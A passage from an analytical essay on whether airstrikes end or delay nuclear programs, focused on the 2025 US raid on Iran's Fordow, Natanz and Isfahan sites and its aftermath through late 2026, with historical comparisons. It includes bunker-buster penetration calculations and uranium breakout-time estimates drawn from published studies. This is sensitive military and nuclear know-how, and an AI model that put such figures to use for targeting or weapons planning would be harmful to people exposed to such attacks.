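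It also gave Iran nine days' warning that Fordow might be next. On 19 June a satellite photographed 16 dump trucks outside the tunnel entrances, and before the American raid Iran had filled all six entrances with rock and sand and put concrete caps over the ventilation shafts. A surprise attack on the first night would have hit Fordow while it was still open, but the attackers would have had to get past intact air defenses.

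### Fifteen years and 25 minutes

In 2009 an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists in underground targets, saw classified photographs of Fordow, then a large construction project in the mountains of Iran. He and a colleague studied the site for about 15 years, according to an article from the Pentagon's own news service, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025). They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could reach Fordow's underground halls, and they worked with industry on the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, or MOP. The work took hundreds of test shots and many full-scale drops.

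The MOP is older than this account suggests, and was not invented for Fordow. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *30,000-pound bomb reaches milestone*, dated December 2007, already shows a mock-up of it. The two officers probably had more influence on its later development. The bomb entered service in 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran* (2026) describes repeated upgrades, including a new fuze that the Air Force tested against a tunnel in 2020. Two more full-scale tests followed in 2024.

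Planning the raid itself took weeks. On the night of 20 June, seven B-2 stealth bombers, each with a crew of two, flew east from Missouri while others flew out over the Pacific as decoys. The flight to Iran took 18 hours and several aerial refuelings. More than 125 aircraft took part, including tankers, fighters and reconnaissance aircraft. As the bombers neared Iran, a submarine launched more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, and fighters flew ahead to draw out and suppress Iranian defenses.

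The first B-2 dropped two MOPs on Fordow at about 2:10 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June. Within the next 25 minutes, the bombers dropped the rest of the 14 MOPs, and then the Tomahawks struck. No Iranian fighters took off, and Caine knew of no shots fired at the bombers on their way in or out.

| Site | Depth of main targets | American weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow | 80 to 90 m, in rock | 12 MOPs |
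| Natanz | 8 to 23 m, under earth and concrete | 2 MOPs |
| Isfahan | Tunnels too deep for the MOP | More than 24 Tomahawks, at surface targets |

### Why rock stops a bomb

Drawings in the press before the raid showed the MOP boring 60 meters down and exploding beside the centrifuges. The 60-meter figure comes from the U.S. Air Force, which said the bomb would penetrate "up to 200 feet underground". The actual depth depends mostly on what the bomb hits.

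A standard formula is in Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, which draws on decades of tests at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. For anything that strikes faster than 200 feet a second, the depth D in feet is

D = 0.00178 · S · N · (W/A)^0.7 · (V − 100)

where W is the weight in pounds, A the cross-section in square inches, V the speed in feet per second, N a number for the shape of the nose and S a number for how easily the ground gives way.

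The MOP weighs about 30,000 pounds and is 31.5 inches across, which gives 38.5 pounds per square inch of cross-section. That figure raised to the power 0.7 is 12.9. If N is 1, for a fairly sharp nose, and the bomb arrives at 1,000 feet a second, the depth is 20.6 × S feet, or 6.3 × S meters.

Everything else depends on S. For soils, Young gives a table of values based on tests. For rock the formula is

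S = 12 · (c · Q)^(−0.3)

where c is the pressure in pounds per square inch that crushes an intact sample, and Q runs from 0.1 for badly broken rock to 1 for rock without cracks. The rock in this example has a strength of 15,000 pounds per square inch.

| Ground | S | Depth of one MOP |
|---|---|---|
| Moist clay | 10 | 63 m |
| Sand | 6 | 38 m |
| Strong rock, badly cracked (Q = 0.2) | 1.09 | 6.8 m |
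| Strong rock, almost unbroken (Q = 0.9) | 0.69 | 4.4 m |

The Air Force's 200 feet is about right for clay. For strong rock it is roughly ten times too much.

A faster impact would drive the bomb somewhat deeper. The National Academies' *Earth-Penetrator Weapons*, part of a 2005 study of nuclear bunker-busters, gives 500 meters a second as a reasonable maximum for a heavy bomb dropped from high altitude. At that speed every depth in the table grows by about 70%, and the last becomes 7.4 meters. In Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), NPR science editor Geoff Brumfiel did a similar calculation with an equation from the same study and got 80 meters in silty clay and 7.9 meters in medium-strength rock.

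These are rough numbers. Young says the estimate of S for rock can be off by 20% to 100%, mainly because geologists describe the same rock differently, and the National Academies report that some penetrators went 50% deeper in tests than predicted. But even if the MOP went twice as far as Brumfiel calculated, it would stop about 16 meters into the mountain, less than a fifth of the way to the halls.

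A Los Alamos scientist who inspected the result of a MOP test provides evidence on the other side. In The War Zone's *Los Alamos Scientist’s Insights On The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator*, he describes a big hole running down into a chamber that engineers had mined in hard rock to imitate a bunker. So the bomb can break into a rock chamber, but whether the test suggests it could break into Fordow depends on how deep the test chamber was.

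The formula also shows why a much heavier bomb penetrates only somewhat deeper. In 2005 Israel got approval to buy a 5,000-pound penetrating bomb about 37 cm across. The MOP is six times as heavy, but it is also much wider, so at the same speed and with the same nose shape it penetrates only about a fifth deeper. It also carries nearly eight times as much explosive, which matters more once a bomb gets inside.

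### Down the ventilation shafts

Planners have long known that they can reach deeper than a single bomb allows by dropping another into the same hole. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force considered dropping up to four on one spot. The first bomb removes some of the ground and cracks what lies beneath, which lets the next one go deeper. In the table, a bomb penetrates more than 50% deeper in badly cracked rock than in almost unbroken rock.

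The second bomb has to land in the crater left by the first, though. Raas and Long estimated the odds for a pair of Israel's 5,000-pound bombs at Natanz. They assumed that each bomb had a 90% chance of working and a 60% chance of landing exactly on its aim point, and that half of the near misses would still fall in the crater. On those assumptions, the pair had about a 50% chance of getting through. Other plausible assumptions gave odds from 12% to 70%.

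The halls at Natanz are shallow, so a 50% success rate per pair of bombs was good enough. Raas and Long proposed dropping twelve pairs and expected six bombs to explode inside, three in each hall. The same method would have failed at Fordow. If the first MOP went 4.4 meters into the rock and each of five more went another 6.8 meters, the six would reach 38 meters. At the higher impact speed they would reach about 66 meters, still short of the halls. Both figures assume that every bomb lands at the bottom of the hole left by the one before.

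But Fordow's builders had dug two ventilation shafts through the rock, and the American planners targeted those. Caine said on 26 June that six bombs went to each shaft, Good Morning America reported. The first blew off the concrete cap, the next four fell into the shaft at more than 1,000 feet a second and exploded inside the complex, and the sixth was a spare in case one failed. He said that most of the damage would have come from the blast and the pressure wave tearing through open tunnels.

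A bomb's pressure wave can ruin a centrifuge even if the bomb doesn't land near it. Grossi pointed out after the raid that the machines are so finely balanced that even small vibrations can destroy them. But shock waves weaken quickly in rock. Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley geophysicist who worked on the National Academies study, told Brumfiel that Fordow's position under the mountain's ridge probably gave it the most protection available. Cracks in the rock can also turn a bomb off course or disperse its blast.

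The attack therefore depended on intelligence that the earlier raids had not needed. The pilots at Osirak had to know where the reactor was, while the planners for Fordow had to know where two shafts came out, where they led, how thick the caps were, and how long a bomb would take to fall to the right level. They could learn much of this only by watching the site while Iran was building it, which is a strong argument for finding such sites early.

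Checking the result was harder. More than two weeks after the strikes, senior officials at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose staff had spent 15 years on the target, could not say whether the bombs had reached the halls, according to *Pentagon Office That Designed Bombs for Iran Strikes Can't Say* (2025).

### Why the bombers left the Isfahan tunnels alone

No B-2 bombed Isfahan, even though its tunnels were thought to hold more of the uranium than any other site. Caine told senators in a classified briefing that the site was so deep that the bombs probably would not have worked, according to people who heard him and spoke to Bertrand and Cohen. A few days earlier, CSIS had suggested that the B-2s might have avoided Isfahan because it had stronger air defenses, or because nothing the Americans wanted to hit there was deep enough to need a MOP.

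An attacker who can't reach an underground hall can still try to block its entrances, and cruise missiles are powerful enough for that. Grossi reported after the raid that the strikes on Isfahan hit entrances to the tunnels. Blocking a tunnel stops trucks and containers only until someone digs it out. Jeffrey Lewis, a weapons expert at the Middlebury Institute, saw in satellite images that at least one entrance was clear again by 27 June.

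Iran had already sealed the entrances itself. Rock and earth in a tunnel mouth stop a blast from traveling inward and make a commando raid harder, so the blocked entrances protected the uranium, though they also helped Iran's enemies trap it. Blocking entrances helps attackers only if they can keep watching them and are ready to strike again.

### A small stock of bombs

The United States has never said how many MOPs it owns. Unofficial reports put the number at about 20 before the raid, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War signs $61.5 million Boeing contract* (2026). If that is right, the attack used about 70% of them and left about six, just enough to strike one of Fordow's two shafts again.

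Replacing the 14 bombs is slow. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Boeing on Tap for Contract to Replace Iran Raid’s Bunker-Busters* (2025) reported a planned contract of up to $123 million, or nearly $9 million per bomb. The Air Force signed in February 2026. According to the procurement database HigherGov, the contract covers 27 tail kits, which steer the bombs, and 15 other components. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the tail kits are due to start arriving in January 2028, two and a half years after the raid.

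The Air Force calls this its last purchase of MOPs. It wants a successor that weighs no more than 22,000 pounds, probably because its next bomber, the B-21, is smaller than the B-2. A lighter bomb might penetrate as deeply if it is also narrower, but it is unlikely to get through 80 meters of rock. Jeanloz says the 2005 study found that digging deeper is cheaper and easier than penetrating to the same depth. Iran was already tunneling at another site near Natanz, called Pickaxe Mountain.

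### What Raas and Long foresaw

The 2006 paper assessed whether Israel could destroy Iran's nuclear facilities as it had destroyed the Osirak reactor. Its targets were Natanz, the conversion plant at Isfahan and the heavy-water complex near Arak. The paper calculated that 24 bombs of 5,000 pounds and 24 of 2,000 pounds would give reasonable confidence of destroying all three, and it judged the operation no riskier than the Osirak raid.

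The published version of *Osirak Redux?* (Raas and Long, 2007) concluded that guided bombs could by then reliably destroy hard and deeply buried targets without nuclear warheads, and that knowing where the sites were was therefore "the primary limiting factor".

They were right that Israel could hit the three places on their list. It did so in June 2025, including the underground halls at Natanz, without American bombers. They were also right that knowing the sites' locations mattered, though they could not have known that Fordow was missing from their list. A successful raid in 2007 would have left Fordow untouched, and Israel might have believed it had dealt with every enrichment site.

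Raas and Long were too optimistic about how well bombs could penetrate hardened sites. Israel knew where Fordow was for at least 16 years and still had no bomb that could reach it, and the United States needed a special weapon and two existing holes. Isfahan's location was also known. Raas and Long had noticed signs of tunneling there in 2006, and by 2025 even the MOP could not reach the tunnels. Iran had nearly two decades to respond to the bombs they described, and their claim would have held up better if Iran had stopped digging.

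Uncertainty about location did limit what the strikes could do about the uranium itself, which is much easier to move than a centrifuge hall. CIA director John Ratcliffe told lawmakers after the raid that most of the enriched material was buried at Isfahan and Fordow. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator who thought the strikes had "obliterated" the three sites, said after his own briefing that he didn't know where the 900 pounds of highly enriched uranium was and that it had not been among the targets.

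## Did the strikes stop Iran's nuclear program?

The June 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. By early December 2026, after a second and longer war, there was no confirmed sign that Iran had enriched any uranium since the June 2025 bombing. But the IAEA didn't know where Iran's enriched uranium was or how many centrifuges Iran had left. It also couldn't locate a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the first attack. Whether the strikes worked therefore depends on whether they are judged by their effect on Iran's plants, centrifuges, uranium, know-how or intentions.

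### Six estimates of the damage

On the night of the American raid, President Trump said it had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Within two weeks, six other assessments were public that were more cautious or more specific.

| Who made it | Made public | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked | 24 June 2025 | Program set back by a few months |
| Institute for Science and International Security, Washington | 24 June 2025 | Centrifuge enrichment program "effectively destroyed" |
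| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Ability to develop nuclear weapons set back by many years |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June 2025 | Several key sites destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA head | 29 June 2025 | A few cascades could be enriching again within months |
| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | 2 July 2025 | Program set back by one to two years, probably nearer two |

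Israel and the Pentagon had reason to be biased because they were judging their own operations. The Defense Intelligence Agency described its leaked assessment as preliminary and low-confidence. Newspapers reported it two days after the raid, when no one had been inside the halls.

But the estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The Institute, which David Albright leads, was describing an industry of more than 20,000 installed centrifuges, which Iran can't rebuild in months. Grossi was describing a few cascades. Three mid-range cascades of 174 centrifuges each could enrich enough 60% uranium to weapons grade for one bomb in about three weeks. The Institute itself pointed out that Iran still had stocks of enriched uranium, as well as centrifuges it had built but not installed.

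Later events did not settle which estimate was best. Just over eight months passed between the American raid and the start of the next war on 28 February 2026, and no one confirmed any enrichment in that time. This is only slight evidence against the shortest estimate, because the estimates concerned what Iran could do if it tried. The Pentagon's estimate of two years would have run until mid-2027, but the second war made it impossible to find out how long the first strikes would have held Iran back.

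### The plants

Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran dated 4 June, the 2025 attacks affected seven that held nuclear material. These were Fordow, the two plants at Natanz, and four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. The attacks also hit the unfinished reactor near Arak and, according to Iran, its new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

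On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild any facility damaged in 2025 or 2026, according to WGAU's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). This is the best evidence the attackers have that the strikes worked. His inspectors had not been inside the bombed plants, so he was presumably relying on satellite images, which can't show the inside of an underground hall. But to restore a large plant Iran would have to clear rubble, bring in equipment and reconnect the power, and some of that work would be visible from above. Iran has therefore probably not rebuilt Natanz or Fordow.

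Iran may have little reason to repair the two sites. Both are known targets, and American and Israeli aircraft have hit Natanz in two successive years. A government that wanted to resume enrichment would look for somewhere else, so the lack of repairs is weak evidence of Iran's plans.

The strikes set back Iran's plutonium route to a bomb more completely than its uranium route, because they hit the reactor near Arak before it had ever started up. Iran still has a 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran and shielded cells for handling radioactive material, none of which the IAEA can currently monitor. By the usual rule of thumb, a reactor of that size could make at most about 1.6 kg of plutonium a year, and this one would make less because it burns fuel enriched to 20%. At that rate, Iran would need at least five years to make enough for a bomb. The plutonium route was the smaller danger, though,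 because Iran's uranium program had been much closer to producing a weapon.

Ratcliffe told lawmakers that the loss of Iran's only plant for making uranium metal would take years to overcome. A weapon needs this metal, and Iran would now have to make it somewhere else. But a first bomb needs only about 25 kg, which a well-equipped laboratory could make, so Iran would not have to replace the whole plant.

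### The centrifuges

The direct hits and power failure at Natanz and the shock at Fordow probably ruined most of the centrifuges Iran had installed by June 2025, though no inspector has confirmed this.

Centrifuges in storage are a bigger problem. Inspectors lost count of them more than four years before the attacks, and the IAEA can't tell whether Iran is still making more. Israel bombed several centrifuge workshops, but that didn't destroy machines that had already left them.

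Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, since the fall of 2025, according to *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), an analysis for the Israeli news site Ynet. If that is right, Iran kept more than a handful of spare parts, but the number of centrifuges matters a great deal and is not public.

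### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. About 834 kg was in solid forms such as fuel, and the rest was uranium hexafluoride. The table shows how long one cascade of 174 mid-range centrifuges would take to make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, starting from each grade, on the same assumptions as before.

| Enriched up to | Amount, June 2025 | Time for one cascade to make one bomb's worth |
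|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 3.7 years |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 2 years |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 8 months |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 2 months |

Iran's uranium enriched to 5% is in theory enough for about a dozen bombs, but each would take about twelve times as much enrichment work as a bomb made from the 60% material. Getting rid of the 440.9 kg of 60% material would therefore be worth as much to an attacker as destroying eleven of every twelve surviving centrifuges.

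The 60% stock is also the easiest to hide. As uranium hexafluoride it weighs about 650 kg, not counting the steel cylinders, and one truck could carry it. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium in it before the attacks. The rest is estimated from how the plants had been running.

American officials have mostly said that the uranium is underground and that Iran can't easily get at it. In October 2026 Trump said Iran's "nuclear is buried under millions of tons of mountain", as quoted in The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump* (2026). That may be true of much of the uranium. The IAEA knew that uranium enriched to 20% and 60% had been stored in the tunnels at Isfahan. American bombers didn't strike those tunnels because they were too deep.

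But Iran can dig, and on 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to those tunnels. The agency asked to go in and count the material, and Iran refused. The images can't show whether the vehicles were bringing uranium out, taking equipment in, or strengthening the entrance against another attack.

So the uranium may all be where it was in June 2025, or Iran may have spread it among several sites. By November 2026 the US government was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program* (2026). The offer suggests that American officials think there is still something worth finding, but it doesn't prove that the United States has lost track of the uranium, because a reward is also a cheap way to recruit informants.

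### What inspectors lost

Safeguards depend on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material has been since inspectors counted it. If the record breaks, inspectors have to find and count everything again, and they can't be sure they have found it all. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, but by December 2026 it had not seen Iran's for nearly 18 months.

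On 9 September 2025, two months after Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It called for Iran to report on the bombed sites and the material in them, but Iran never did. On 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information on the stockpile, and Iran canceled the agreement the same day.

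Inspectors could do some work in Iran until 28 February 2026, when the new attacks stopped it again. They inspected the Bushehr power station from 1 to 3 June. The IAEA says they had no access to any other declared site during that reporting period, even though the 2025 attacks had left most of those sites untouched.

Iran's stated reason was security. It wrote to the agency on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". There is some sense in this. Before June 2025 inspectors had reported how many centrifuges were in each hall, and Israel and the United States then bombed the halls. If inspectors now found the uranium and reported its location to the board, both countries would soon know it too. Iran would therefore have a reason to keep the location secret whether or not it was building a bomb.

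The agency referred Iran to the Security Council, which met on 27 October over objections from Russia and China. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). A few days earlier, Grossi had urged Iran only to take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors back in (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

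### The plant at Isfahan

The fourth enrichment plant shows how much inspectors can lose in a day, since Israel attacked on the date of their first planned visit.

They knew so little about it because of a dispute over the rules. Under a provision called modified Code 3.1, a state has to give the IAEA a plant's design as soon as it decides to build it. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the provision and went back to the older version, which required the design only about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. That could be years after construction began. The IAEA says Iran had no right to make the change.

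In February 2026 inspectors asked twice to see the plant and offered to start by reviewing its design at an office in Tehran. Iran answered that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and did not say whether it had contained any uranium. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant in its confidential report of 13 November.

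The plant could be an empty hall, since Iran had only just declared it and there is no public evidence that Iran installed any centrifuges there. But if the diplomats are right about the location, the plant is in the same tunnels where Iran kept its 60% enriched uranium, so Iran would not have to move the uranium outdoors, where a satellite might see it. At the spacing Iran used at Natanz, one cascade of centrifuges would fit in a space smaller than a tennis court.

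If the attack had started two days later, inspectors would at least have known where the plant was and whether it was ready to run. Israel would probably have learned this too.

### The war of 2026

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026 to advise on how inspectors could verify a deal. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked. Trump's aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to making sure it could never have a nuclear weapon, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026).

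The attacks on nuclear sites that the IAEA describes did less new damage to enrichment than the 2025 attacks did, because less was left to hit. By 3 March the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz had been damaged, and Iran reported two more attacks on the site that month. On 27 March aircraft hit the heavy-water plant near Arak again and damaged it severely.

Iran also reported four attacks on the Bushehr site between early March and late April. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. Israel had avoided bombing a working reactor in 1981, 2007 and 2025. A direct hit on Bushehr's working reactor could have spread radioactive material around the Gulf, and Iran did not enrich uranium at the site.

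The two sides reached a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but strikes resumed in July. By late November, after months of relative quiet, they still had no final settlement. On 2 November, during this quieter period, the United States bombed Qeshm, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump said the next day that American forces had watched Iran build a facility there for two months before hitting it. In *Trump Says US Watched Iran Build Air Defense Facility on Qeshm Island*, DeCamp (2026) reported that it was an anti-aircraft site and not part of the nuclear program. DeCamp was writing for Antiwar.com, a site that campaigns against American military action abroad. A US official told Axios instead that American forces hit a missile launcher after Iran fired at one of their aircraft.

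About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait before the war. DeCamp wrote that Iran was still attacking commercial ships in November. Fuel prices had risen enough to become a liability for Trump's party before that month's midterm elections, and Trump argued that higher prices were worth it to keep Iran from getting a bomb. The war had other aims too, so the effort to stop the nuclear program doesn't account for all of the harm. But keeping up the pressure on Iran has still required much more than the 2025 raid, which took American forces a single night.

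### Pickaxe Mountain and Behjatabad

Trump spent the second half of 2026 threatening to attack Pickaxe Mountain, a site just over a mile from Natanz, but US forces had not struck it by late November. Iran announced plans for nuclear work there in 2020, after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. According to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), the facility is up to 100 meters down in granite, which would make it deeper than Fordow. Iran has fenced the site and strengthened several tunnel entrances since mid-2025, and it has never let inspectors in.

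Accounts conflict about what is inside Pickaxe Mountain. Israel believes Iran has stored advanced centrifuges and part of its enriched uranium there, according to *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026). Iran says there is no nuclear activity at the site. On 26 November, Trump said the United States had seen no "real activity" in the area recently, and promised to hit the site if he ordered new attacks. Israel's claim could still be true, because stored centrifuges don't produce activity that a satellite could see.

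In July Trump said that an attack would probably come "pretty soon". Ben-Yishai gave three conditions for an attack: proof of nuclear activity, a new supply of American bunker-busting bombs (MOPs), and planning accurate to within meters. Parts for new MOPs are not due to start arriving until 2028. To plan an attack that precisely, the United States would need to know Pickaxe Mountain as well as it knew Fordow's ventilation shafts.

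A Pentagon agency has hurried to test weapons that may penetrate deeper than the MOP, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026). Trump has ruled out using a nuclear weapon. If the new bombs don't work, he could still order attacks on the entrances, which would trap whatever is inside until Iran dug it out.

In late November Albright's Institute drew attention to another site, near Behjatabad, about 40 miles from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible construction began in December 2025, six months after the first strikes. By 24 November 2026 satellite images showed at least four active tunnel entrances, checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The Institute thought the work was unusually fast and said that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out".

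Many tunnels in Iran would meet that low standard. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Cook that Behjatabad looks like other Iranian missile bases, though it was too early to be sure. A missile base is the more likely explanation, since Iran has needed to protect its missiles in two wars. But inspectors have no way to check. Under the rules it now follows, Iran would not have to declare a nuclear plant there until shortly before uranium arrived.

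### Know-how and intentions

Israel also tried to destroy Iran's nuclear expertise by killing its scientists. Israel's ambassador in Paris, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press in June 2025 that Israel had killed at least 14 of them, and claimed that this alone had set the program back by years. The killings probably did the most damage to weapon design, where a small group had experience that is hard to get from documents. They probably mattered less for enrichment, because Iran had been running centrifuges for nearly two decades with a large workforce, whose written records other engineers can learn from. A week after the American raid, Grossi said that nobody could undo what Iran had learned.

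There is even less evidence about what Iran's leaders want. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Since then, Iran has hidden its uranium from inspectors and kept digging, while insisting that its program is peaceful. At the Security Council in October, its deputy ambassador ignored the demand for inspectors and complained that the council worried about inspections in Iran when Israel had nuclear weapons.

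Iran would behave this way if it had decided to build a bomb, wanted to keep its uranium to trade in negotiations, or mainly feared being bombed again. The last two explanations seem to fit the long delay better. If Iran had chosen to build a bomb in the summer of 2025, and had access to its uranium and a few working cascades, it could have finished the enrichment by the end of that year. Nothing suggests it did. But its uranium may have been out of reach, in which case the delay isn't evidence of what it wanted.

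### Did the strikes work?

The best argument that the strikes stopped Iran's nuclear program is that Iran has had no confirmed production of enriched uranium since. Before the strikes, IAEA reports show, its stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from 274.8 kg in early February 2025 to 440.9 kg by 13 June, or about 40 kg a month, which is roughly enough for one bomb. At that rate, Iran would have made about 700 kg more by December 2026. It was also about to install better centrifuges at Fordow and open a new plant.

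Iran would now have to do in secret what it used to do openly. It would need to dig out the uranium, set up cascades, make metal and build a weapon while two governments that have attacked it twice are watching. They could catch it and bomb it again at any stage. The Qeshm strike shows that the threat is real, although an anti-aircraft site in the open is much easier to find than a cascade in a tunnel.

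Much of this depends on assuming that Iran would have continued at the same rate. It was negotiating with the United States when Israel attacked in 2025. A deal might have limited its stock or removed it from the country, and inspectors could have confirmed this. The talks might also have failed, as the 60-day deadline had already passed.

The case against the strikes is that they may have left other countries with less warning of an Iranian bomb. In late 2024 Albright and his colleagues thought Iran could make enough uranium for a bomb in a week or less. If Iran still has its 60% uranium and has one working cascade, it would now need about two months. The strikes would then have delayed enrichment by about seven weeks, but they also led to the loss of the inspectors who would have raised the alarm. If Iran had begun enriching to 90% at Fordow in early 2025, there was a good chance that visiting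 inspectors would have noticed within days. Iran could now do this in an undeclared tunnel, and other countries might not find out until it tested a bomb.

That is close to the worst case, and it leaves out the time to set up the cascade and build the weapon. If the uranium is stuck behind collapsed tunnels and the spare centrifuges are few or broken, Iran could be years from a bomb. Outsiders can't rule out either possibility because the evidence is underground.

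The strikes seem to have delayed Iran's program substantially without ending it. They ended large-scale enrichment at the known plants, and 18 months without confirmed production is a real gain. But the attackers do not seem to have trusted the delay to last. Trump had said the program was obliterated, yet he went to war again eight months after the strikes, partly to stop it. Nine months into that war, he was still threatening to bomb another mountain site.

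## Taken together, do strikes end, delay or provoke nuclear programs?

In all four cases the attackers destroyed buildings, and in at least three they delayed the program. Programs have ended after bombing only in Iraq after 1991, where inspectors did most of the dismantling, and apparently in Syria, where a civil war helped. Nobody has shown that bombing changed what any of these governments wanted.

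| | Osirak, 1981 | Iraq, 1991 | Al Kibar, 2007 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or hardened | Neither | Mostly hidden | Hidden | Hardened, with some material hidden |
| Force | One raid by eight bombers | Six-week air campaign, then demolition by inspectors | One raid | Twelve-day campaign including 14 MOPs, then a second war |
| Main intelligence | Public location, US satellite pictures | Satellites before the war; inspectors, seized papers and spies' tips after it | Photographs from inside, matched to satellite images | Inspectors' reports, 15 years of studying Fordow |
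| Timing | Shortly before start-up | During a secret rush for a bomb | Shortly before start-up | After Iran had 60% enriched uranium for about nine bombs |
| Building destroyed | Yes | Most of the known sites | Yes | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged, deep tunnels not |
| Capability delayed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for an unknown time |
| Program ended | No, it grew | Yes, mostly by inspectors | Apparently | No |
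| Aim abandoned | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |

Analysts of the attacks on Iran mostly expect them only to delay its nuclear program. Dolzikova writes in *Darya Dolzikova comments on US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* that military action alone can only roll the program back "by degrees". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that even a full-scale air war could not destroy the program without ground troops.

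These judgments fit Iran better than Syria, because a program that depends on one reactor is much easier to set back. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, estimates that replacing a reactor, or switching to enrichment, takes at least five to seven years, but he thought Iran's centrifuge program could recover a significant capability in one or two. He also points out that even a high success rate achieves little against a stockpile. Iran then had enough enriched uranium for about twenty bombs, so destroying 90% of it would have left enough for two.

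### Attacks made and attacks considered

After Israel bombed Al Kibar in 2007, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps set out to list every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case where a government seriously considered one but held back. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) summarizes what they learned about when states attack and when attacks work.

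Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) analyzed the cases up to 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* to explain when states attack nuclear programs. They found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. States were more likely to attack when the other state would seem more dangerous with a bomb, which depended largely on whether the two had fought before and whether the target was a dictatorship. Fuhrmann adds in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that every non-nuclear state attacked so far was undemocratic, although the democracies Britain, France, India and Australia had all built or considered building a bomb.

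In January 2012 the two used this pattern to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with the country. Israel did attack 13 years later, which counts somewhat against their forecast, but the attack is consistent with their theory because Israel and Iran had struck each other directly in 2024.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

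This result rests on narrow evidence, because only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Osirak and Al Kibar. Each hit a single reactor that had not started up, and scholars still dispute whether the Osirak raid caused any delay. The comparison with wartime attacks is also uneven because wartime attackers often had other aims. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iranian industry.

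A newer dataset, in Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, lists 70 known operations between 1940 and 2023. It is larger because it covers more kinds of attack, including sabotage, cyberattacks and killings of scientists. Her *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2024) reports that killings were the most common, followed by airstrikes. She counts 15 operations in the early 2020s, more than in the whole of the 1980s. Some of that rise may come from better reporting, and some entries are doubtful, such as Russian hacking of American laboratories for unknown reasons. Her count doesn't measure whether the operations work, so she relies on other studies for that. They mostly find that cyberattacks and killings delay a program without stopping it.

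### Heavy water in Norway

The earliest case in both datasets is the Allied effort against the Norsk Hydro heavy water plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. Germany's reactor project depended on heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium, and Vemork was the only large source.

British commandos tried to attack the plant in 1942 and failed. Norwegian resistance fighters attacked it too, with Allied support. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, but according to Fuhrmann this set production back by only a few months. Germany then tried to move its heavy water and equipment out of Norway, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

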